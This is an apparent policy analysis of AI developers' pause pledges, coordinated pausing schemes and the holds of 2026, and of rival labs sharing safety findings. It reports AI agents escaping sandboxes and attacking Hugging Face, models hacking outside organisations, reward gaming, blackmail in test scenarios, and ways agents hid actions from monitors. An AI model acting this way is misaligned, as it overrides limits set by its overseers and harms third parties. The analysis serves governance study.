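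### When four signatures out of five suffice

A contract that needs every signature gives every company a veto. The obvious remedy is to let it take effect with fewer signatures, but this invites free-riding. Suppose five companies share the market instead of two, with the same flaw in all their systems and the other numbers unchanged. Each company then earns the following:

| Outcome | H = 400 | H = 800 |
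|---|---|---|
| All five deploy | −20 | −60 |
| All five withhold | 10 | 10 |
| Four withhold and one deploys: each of the four | −40 | −80 |
| Four withhold and one deploys: the fifth | 60 | 20 |

If the contract needs all five signatures, each company signs, because 10 is better than −20 or −60. If four suffice, the fifth company does better by staying out, since it then has the market to itself, even at H = 800, which was enough to make two companies match each other's restraint. The other four end up worse off than if the contract had failed, because they earn nothing and the fifth company's deployment exposes them to the whole danger. A company that foresees this will not provide the fourth signature.

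Partial agreements make more sense if the systems fail independently. With H = 400 and no contract, three of the five companies would then deploy and get −75 each. A fourth would stay out, because it would gain a quarter of the market, worth 25, but lose 29 through the added risk. A contract among four gives each signer −40, which is more than any of them would get without it. But the outsider gets 60, so each company would prefer to be the outsider and may delay signing in the hope that the others sign first.

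The choice of threshold therefore depends on whether systems share their flaws. If they do, every company able to build such a system has to be on the list, including any that dismisses the danger and would never sign. An outsider too far behind to build an equally dangerous system matters less.

### Promises that depend on a company's own tests

Many promises that developers have made depend on conditions unrelated to what their rivals do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company policies commonly include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company can put safeguards in place. Such a commitment is unconditional in the sense used here, because it binds the company whatever its competitors do.

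The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are also conditional. The signers agreed to continue developing a system "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds" (quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, 2025). In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Fortune (2024) pointed out that the agreement was not legally binding, set no specific thresholds and did not cover competitors that had not signed. Since each company judges its own risks, a signer could keep its promise and still deploy a system that the others thought dangerous.

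Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, began in 2023 with a stronger version of the same promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The only exception was for an extreme emergency. The promise exposed Anthropic to the loss that a conditional pledge is meant to avoid, and the company withdrew it in February 2026.

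### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's Charter of 2018 contains the oldest of these clauses about competitors. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The usual conditional pledge requires a rival to stop, but this one takes effect because a rival is ahead. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and left the details to case-by-case agreements. The promise is easy to escape because OpenAI decides which rivals count as value-aligned.

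Later policies allow developers to relax their commitments if rivals don't adopt similar safeguards. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Google DeepMind set fewer conditions in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, where it wrote that its adoption of the measures "may depend on" whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones.

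Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic attributed this to a collective action problem, and added that a careful developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

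The policy has an appendix of "competitor-contingent commitments", which apply when Anthropic "can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same". These are true conditional pledges, and the appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. But Anthropic, not an outsider, decides whether the condition is met. The company also kept a promise to hold back dangerous systems by itself, but only while it is well ahead. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing Axios, quotes the limit as "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Neither provision applies when rivals are close behind and are not holding back, which is when competitive pressure is strongest.

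An escape clause ("hold unless rivals go ahead") and a conditional pledge ("hold if rivals hold") allow the same final outcomes but give the companies different starting points. Two companies with escape clauses both hold until one sees the other go ahead, while two with conditional pledges may both carry on as each waits for evidence about the other. In an assurance game, the starting point can decide which of the two stable outcomes the companies reach, so replacing a firm promise with a conditional one is a loss even if the company's preferences have not changed. With escape clauses, however, one reckless developer can release all the others at once.

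Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, Axios reported in July 2026 (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

### Waiting for others or moving first

In January, Hassabis said he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused. This has the form of a conditional pledge, but he was answering a question and spoke about what he would advocate, not what Google DeepMind would do. Anthropic came closer to a pledge in June with *When AI builds itself*, an essay on systems that might design their own successors. In a sentence quoted by Lawfare, the company wrote "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. The word "expect" makes this more a forecast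 than a promise. The sentence names no companies, sets no date and does not say who would judge the evidence.

Fudan University's centre for AI governance concluded that the proposal could work only if both American and Chinese laboratories took part. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, called it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism is fair if the condition covers everyone and nobody is collecting signatures. Naming the companies and setting an expiry date would show which of them refused.

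The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, doubts that conditional promises are easier to obtain than unilateral ones. A conditional promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies seldom do. He prefers that one company pause on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and product work, and end the pause if others do not follow. This reverses the order of a conditional pledge, because the company pauses before it knows how its rivals will respond. In the payoff model, the company loses by pausing alone for a while, but its rivals can observe an action instead of a statement.

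Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised campaigners for demanding that companies stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, sides with the campaigners but notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the two sides differ less in practice than their rhetoric suggests.

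In September, Altman matched Anthropic's unconditional pledge on evaluator access the same day, which shows that moving first can work when the step is cheap. But Mowshowitz writes that both companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If companies fall short on a promise that costs them little revenue, a matching promise to withhold a profitable system deserves more doubt.

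### The pledges of November 2026

On 9 November the French government announced the Paris call for AI safety and security. According to BetaKit, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined it, along with ten companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Libnanews (2026) reported seven companies, including Microsoft. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, "to prevent cascading systemic risks". Cohere signed although its chief executive had likened Amodei's plan to a cartel two months earlier. A promise to shut down a malfunctioning system restricts competition far less than a common limit on progress.

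The commitment to shut systems down is unconditional, since it does not depend on what rivals do. However, it covers emergencies after deployment and does not oblige a company to withhold a system it only has doubts about. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, and the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. A signer that shut down a faulty but popular system could therefore lose customers to Google or Meta, a risk that making the commitment conditional on rivals' actions would have removed.

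Three weeks later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation and described steps that Anthropic was already taking, which he called "voluntary and unilateral". The company had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its safety and security work was not good enough by then. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue during the delay, and that models the company has found safe for internal use may do security and safety research during the 14 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei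 outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

These steps include both pausing and withholding, and they do not depend on what OpenAI or anyone else does. However, Anthropic can escape them because it decides when its safeguards are good enough and which research counts as safety work. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check the new one. But the newsletter also gives a reason to believe that a delay took place, since Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Prospectus law enforces the pledge only incidentally, but it makes Anthropic's account more credible than a blog post alone would.

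OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. According to Tech Trenches, the post's central commitment is never to build superintelligence if doing so would mean losing control of it, and OpenAI asked every frontier developer to promise the same. The post set no numerical threshold or timetable and named no enforcement body. OpenAI's promise does not depend on other developers making it, but without a defined trigger, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it until it was too late.

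Amodei's essay also complicates Anthropic's June statement. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI brings great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first objection disappears if everyone pauses. Mowshowitz therefore asked him to state plainly whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, which would show whether Anthropic's willingness to pause depends on its rivals. Amodei also said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. That promise does not depend on rivals, and its only test is the company's own belief.

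The 14 days are much shorter than the 60 to 90 days, extendable by an agency, that Amodei wants a law to impose on every frontier developer. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models led to a loss of control, the waiting periods would delay it by only 84 days in total. He believes that a company that might destroy the world should delay unconditionally. An assurance contract could test how much of the gap between 14 and 60 days comes from fear of rivals. Anthropic could offer to wait 60 days as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the same promise, and if they refused, it would not have to wait any longer than it does now.

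## How a joint hold would start, spread and end, and what happened in 2026

Companies that promise to hold back together need a procedure for deciding when to stop and when to start again. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, researchers at GovAI, set one out in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under their scheme, if one developer's model fails a safety test, its rivals pause too. Between July and November 2026, several developers each decided on their own to pause training or withhold finished models, so the year's events tested only some steps of the scheme.

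### The coordinated pausing scheme

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put adequate precautions in place.
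5. They resume the paused work only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

Company safety policies already contain versions of most of these steps. The scheme adds a pause by rivals that have not failed any test, which makes most sense if their systems have the same flaws. A joint pause also encourages honest testing, because a company has less reason to avoid finding problems if it won't have to stop alone. But a company that has fallen behind loses little from an industry-wide pause, so it might declare a failure to halt the leader.

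Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the loosest, pausing is entirely voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the next, developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers all agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires developers to run the tests and pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

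Without a law, only the collective agreement and the common auditor are forms of joint restraint. Public pressure can at most lead companies to stop in parallel, with no assurance that their rivals will do the same. Alaga and Schuett consider the scheme promising but acknowledge practical and legal obstacles, especially the risk of violating antitrust law. That risk is greatest for the two joint versions, because companies that stop under public pressure have made no agreement with one another.

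### What the signers would have to settle beforehand

An agreement must define failure, and a written definition can leave much to judgement. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It confirmed the level on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). An agreement that required confirmation would have started the hold 25 days later than one that applied as soon as OpenAI announced it could not rule out the level.

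Capability tests would also miss failures of behaviour. OpenAI told one internal model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed a benchmark's instructions and posted the results publicly on GitHub, a code-hosting site. An agreement limited to dangerous capabilities would not count this as a failure, though a strict one might.

Someone also has to judge the evidence, and a company's own staff may be too lenient. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks by trial and error and earns rewards for success. Automated monitors flagged some of these tasks as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings, and flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

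OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an internal rule for responding to likely breaches of critical security boundaries. When the company's monitors detect one, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule settles in advance what triggers a pause, who judges the alarm and how long they have. A joint hold could also require a pause unless the alarm is shown to be false, but with judges from outside the company and a deadline of days instead of minutes.

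The signers would also have to list the activities that must stop, such as training, testing, internal use and release. Deciding what rivals must stop is harder, because their "related" work may not resemble the work that caused the failure. If Astra's hacking ability had triggered a joint hold, a developer with a much weaker model would have had nothing equally dangerous to stop, but it could have used the time to catch up. One solution is to set a capability level that no signer may exceed during the hold.

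Rivals cannot join a hold they do not know about, so the agreement must also specify who receives notice. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration of its plan to delay Astra. OpenAI also announced the decision publicly, so its competitors could read about it, but the announcement contained no requests to them.

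Finally, the developers must decide how the hold ends. A fixed period is easy to plan around but may expire before anyone has solved the problem, whereas a hold that lasts until the problem is solved may never end. If each developer decides for itself when to resume, those that never failed a test will probably resume first, and the company that reported the danger will fall behind because it was honest. If everybody waits for the slowest company, that company can keep the others from resuming. An outside auditor could set a common date, but only if the companies had given it the authority to refuse them permission to resume.

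### Anthropic's early holds

Some of the year's holds came before the attack on Hugging Face. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was gaming its rewards, for example by addressing notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned. The company threw away three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy of the model. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. These holds had a clear condition for resuming, which Anthropic set and applied itself.

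Gizmodo reported that Anthropic also said in April that it would not release its Mythos model to the public, because of cybersecurity concerns. By June it had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, and it released a safer version that month. Restricting access in this way costs a company less than keeping the model entirely in the laboratory, because the company can still earn some revenue from it.

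### The holds of July and August

OpenAI had already begun to restrict its research when it announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the other work case by case.

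OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It disclosed this pause on 18 August, describing it in the past tense, but its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. OpenAI said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

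The new monitoring continued after the pause was lifted. OpenAI estimated that it used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. A rival that resumed without similar monitoring would save that expense, so a joint agreement would need to cover both the hold and the safeguards that remain after it.

Astra's hold began for a different reason, since Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. After the 7 August announcement, OpenAI slowed Astra's development and stopped any internal work on it that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was as dangerous as it had feared, and on 3 September it began to release the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

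OpenAI could do this because its condition for release was adequate safeguards, not a harmless model. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also added separate filters to catch what Astra let through. It limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned a wider programme for defenders.

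This case came closer than any other in 2026 to the test, pause, remedy and resumption in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. The release came 27 days after the public warning. However, OpenAI itself set the threshold, chose the remedy and decided it was good enough.

Anthropic's holds followed its own security failures. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running cyber evaluations on its unreleased models and briefly stopped running its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning (RL) environments for several weeks.

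Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described this as a pause in training unreleased models, but Anthropic said the pause covered only the riskier environments. By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most RL had restarted, although some RL environments still awaited a manual review or an improved monitor. Anthropic justified resuming by citing a new system that blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment, stronger isolation, and rules that outside testers had to accept.

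Pausing outside evaluations prevents accidents during testing, but it also interrupts the supply of independent evidence that a joint scheme would need to decide whether anyone should hold back a model.

### The September pause and the shelved model

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause was broader, covering RL training, evaluation and the internal running of its most capable models. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company prepared to resume by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring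 and shutdown systems, and resumed work on 1 October.

OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Under a joint hold, a rival that relied on public announcements would have kept waiting for those three weeks. One day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

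While the September pause was in force, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that this happened on 28 September because of safety concerns among the company's researchers. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This was withholding in the strict sense, but for a different reason from the August hold on Astra, which was based on what the model could do. Adding filters for dangerous requests may be less effective at settling doubts about what GPT-6.1 Astra would do without permission.

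Other developers held back more quietly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). He also implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, presenting Meta's restraint as an alternative to coordination. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Developers can also restrict early access for commercial reasons, such as managing demand, so a limited launch is weak evidence of doubt about safety unless the developer gives that reason.

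### Whether any hold spread

In July and August, OpenAI and Anthropic held back similar work at overlapping times. The clearest link is that, according to Anthropic, OpenAI's disclosure prompted the July investigation in which Anthropic found its own incidents. This is roughly how the third step of the scheme is meant to work. But Anthropic paused because of what it found in its own records, and it might not have paused if it had found nothing. Under coordinated pausing, it would have stopped related work as soon as it heard from OpenAI.

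Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw the August pauses as a direct result of the open letter of 28 July, including the commentator Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher. The letter may have influenced how long the companies paused or how openly they discussed the pauses, but it cannot explain OpenAI's first restrictions, which the company says it imposed immediately after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic distinguished its own measures, which it called decisions "within a company", from pacing across the field, which it said required coordination between government and industry.

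Rivals also kept releasing models during the holds. While OpenAI's largest run was on hold, xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August (9to5Mac, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a day after describing its own pauses. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), two days after OpenAI had stopped training. Google announced Argon eight days later, one day before OpenAI resumed.

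These releases do not prove indifference. Anthropic may not have known about OpenAI's pause on 22 September, and companies decide on most launches well in advance. The paused work was also on future models, not the finished ones being launched. But under a joint hold on frontier systems, companies would have had to delay some of these launches or explain why the models were safe enough to release, and no company mentioned a rival's pause as a reason to wait.

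OpenAI wrote on 30 November that it was making consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and gave the September pause as its example. This is more direct evidence that the holds were not coordinated, because a company that had arranged a common hold, or even a regular exchange of information about one, would hardly have written this. The holds were therefore at most parallel, and they overlapped mainly because the companies had suffered similar accidents. Nolan also observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to appear more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers left, a motive that favours short, visible holds.

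Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies still did not seem to have used the time to install serious preventive controls.

Public announcements give an incomplete and slightly flattering record of what companies hold back. They leave out companies that quietly shelve a model, or that postpone a launch and blame the schedule. A developer whose model is late or disappointing can also call the delay caution. Even accidents may take months to become public. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May. A private understanding between two companies might also leave no public trace, especially if their lawyers thought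 it might be illegal. The public record is therefore enough to establish that no company announced a joint hold, but not how much the companies held back.

### October to the statements of 30 November

After OpenAI resumed training, the next large hold came from Anthropic, which delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and stopped general releases. Amodei said that no safety incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Each of the summer's holds, by contrast, had followed an accident or a worrying test result. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, Anthropic went straight to the pause without a failed test.

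The delay has a minimum length and a condition for ending it. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Outsiders could check some of these measures more easily than a general claim that a model has become safer, but Anthropic has not said which of them must be complete before training starts.

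The hold on releases also has limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. A joint agreement would have to settle whether an update counts as a new frontier model before the signers had products waiting for release.

Amodei defended six weeks as a substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. However, METR had estimated earlier in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, even if all work stopped during a delay, which it does not, losing six weeks in a year would leave annual progress at nearly 1.8 times its former level.

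Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish it for waiting. But the rise is little evidence of how investors value restraint, because The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* described it as a rebound from the previous week's fall, and Reuters had reported that the company was planning a separate announcement on encryption. Scripps News reported that Amodei described the postponed launches as "costly delays".

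The Business Times also wrote that Anthropic's postponement echoed OpenAI's recent delays. The holds were similar, but neither company presented its own as a response to the other's. Grande (2026) reported that the two companies' leaders renewed their calls for tighter limits "separately" on 30 November, each citing their own company's voluntary pauses. In a statement hours after Amodei's, OpenAI said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". By then both companies had put themselves at a competitive disadvantage by pausing and had said they wanted common rules, but neither offered to time its next hold to match the other's.

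OpenAI did suggest a possible trigger for such rules, capability thresholds based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It called perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main criterion would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. As a first step, OpenAI decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time, although competitors could learn from them.

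The proposal addresses two of the choices a joint hold requires, the trigger and the condition for resuming. The published perplexity figures would also give rivals some notice that a developer was approaching a threshold. The figures are comparable only if every company measures its models on the same text and none has trained on it. Perplexity also mainly reflects pretraining, while the pauses of August and September largely concerned RL, which can make a model far better at hacking without making it much better at predicting text. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect the kind of failure that led the company to stop in September.

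## Sharing findings of misalignment between rival developers

A company is unlikely to withhold its system over a flaw that only its rival has seen. In the payoff model, with H = 800 and a shared flaw, evidence that raises a company's estimate of the risk from 5 per cent to above 7.5 per cent makes it willing to withhold if its rival does too. The company that supplies the evidence may also gain. If it puts the risk at 10 per cent, it expects to lose 30 if both deploy and to earn 40 if both withhold, so a warning that leads both to withhold raises its expected payoff by 70.

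A company always does better when its rival withholds a system, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. A warning is more convincing if the rival can check it.

### What a company can pass on

| What the company shares | What a rival can do with it | What the rival learns about the company |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the behaviour | Search its own records for anything similar | That the system has the flaw, and some of what it is able to do |
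| The test that exposes the behaviour | Run the test on its own system | What the company looks for and what it may be overlooking |
| An incident report | Check whether the same conditions exist in its own laboratory | Weak points in its security, and what its staff knew and when |
| A remedy | Repair its own system and resume work sooner | Parts of its training and monitoring methods |

The test is the most useful of these for starting a hold, because the rival can run it on its own system and does not have to trust anyone's account. The rival may also find that its system lacks the flaw and has no reason to wait.

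The remedy for a flaw matters most for ending a hold, and it is probably the hardest finding to share. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident lists planned changes to pretraining, reinforcement learning, evaluation and monitoring, areas where developers also compete. If the company that finds a flaw repairs it first and keeps the method secret, the others stay on hold while it moves ahead. But if it must share the method, it has less reason to look for one.

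According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic's staff may tell METR's assessors almost anything except user data, legal matters and details of model architecture. A rival developer could expect to be told less because, unlike METR, it sells a competing model.

### Reasons for silence and for sharing

Ehsan (2026) points out to investors in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that a company that reveals a flaw is harmed immediately, while the whole industry shares the benefit. Customers may leave, and competitors learn where the system fails. A rival with access to the system can also collect its answers and use them to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation.

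Musk has said that if a company released a system after a rival had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". Such liability would make warnings effective, because the recipient could no longer plead ignorance, but it also gives companies a reason not to invite them. Ehsan concludes that testing between rivals "almost certainly cannot stay voluntary", since only companies that take part build up a written record of known risks.

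Lawsuits over incidents add to the fear. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California had sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

Developers have the strongest reason to share findings of misalignment when their systems have a common flaw, because one company's accident can then lead to losses, lawsuits and new restrictions for all of them. Companies also gain from pooling their tests. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) notes that designing a test for misaligned agents involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all. The exercise is good evidence of what rivals can learn from each other.

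### The mutual evaluation of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the API, the interface for outside programmers. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safety filters because they would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models rather than the products that customers use.

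Anthropic's main tool was an agent based on Claude that played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, starting from 250 prompts. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 often behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own best models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with clearly harmful requests, including for help planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

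In a separate set of fictional scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct, o3 used blackmail in 9 per cent of runs and o4-mini in 1 per cent. Another test measured whether a model could complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they were generally more capable under the test software, which discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

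OpenAI (2025) concentrated on four other areas:

- Conflicting instructions. The Claude models were the best at following the developer's rules when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3.
- Jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The Claude models resisted these less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- False statements. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in these tests, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up.
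- Scheming, or covert pursuit of a goal against instructions. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates overall.

Both companies published results that favoured their competitor, which is a sign of honest reporting. They also risked little by publishing, because the models had been on sale for some time and both companies had newer ones by August. The results came too late to affect any decision to withhold these models.

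Testing unfamiliar models also proved difficult. Anthropic's software presented tools in a format that suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using them in about 6 per cent of all conversations. Anthropic left out o3-pro because its software did not support the model. Bowman and colleagues expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because it takes a lot of organising, and they thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better.

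### Attempts to go further in 2026

Earlier in 2026 the two companies discussed formalizing the exercise. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September that they had come close to a deal before the year's security incidents. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding agreement in which each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep data from the tests.

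Rai wrote as though the negotiations were still going on. Ehsan, relying on a podcast's summary, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The word "neared" in the headline fits Ehsan's version better.

The draft agreement did not cover unreleased models, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. This would have protected the companies' most valuable secrets, but it would also have made the agreement nearly useless for withholding risky systems, because each company could test the other's models only after their release.

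In July, Musk suggested that the leading companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security problems, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. In September he called for developers to test one another's models before release. He wanted to include xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three or four Chinese companies, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. Musk said that his rivals had not accepted the idea.

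### The Hugging Face incident

No such arrangement existed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through unauthorised channels, left their isolated test environment and compromised both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board they used, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

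Information about the incident came out in stages:

- May: the behaviour that led to the attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.
- The weeks before the attack: OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
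- 11 to 13 July: the agents attacked Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
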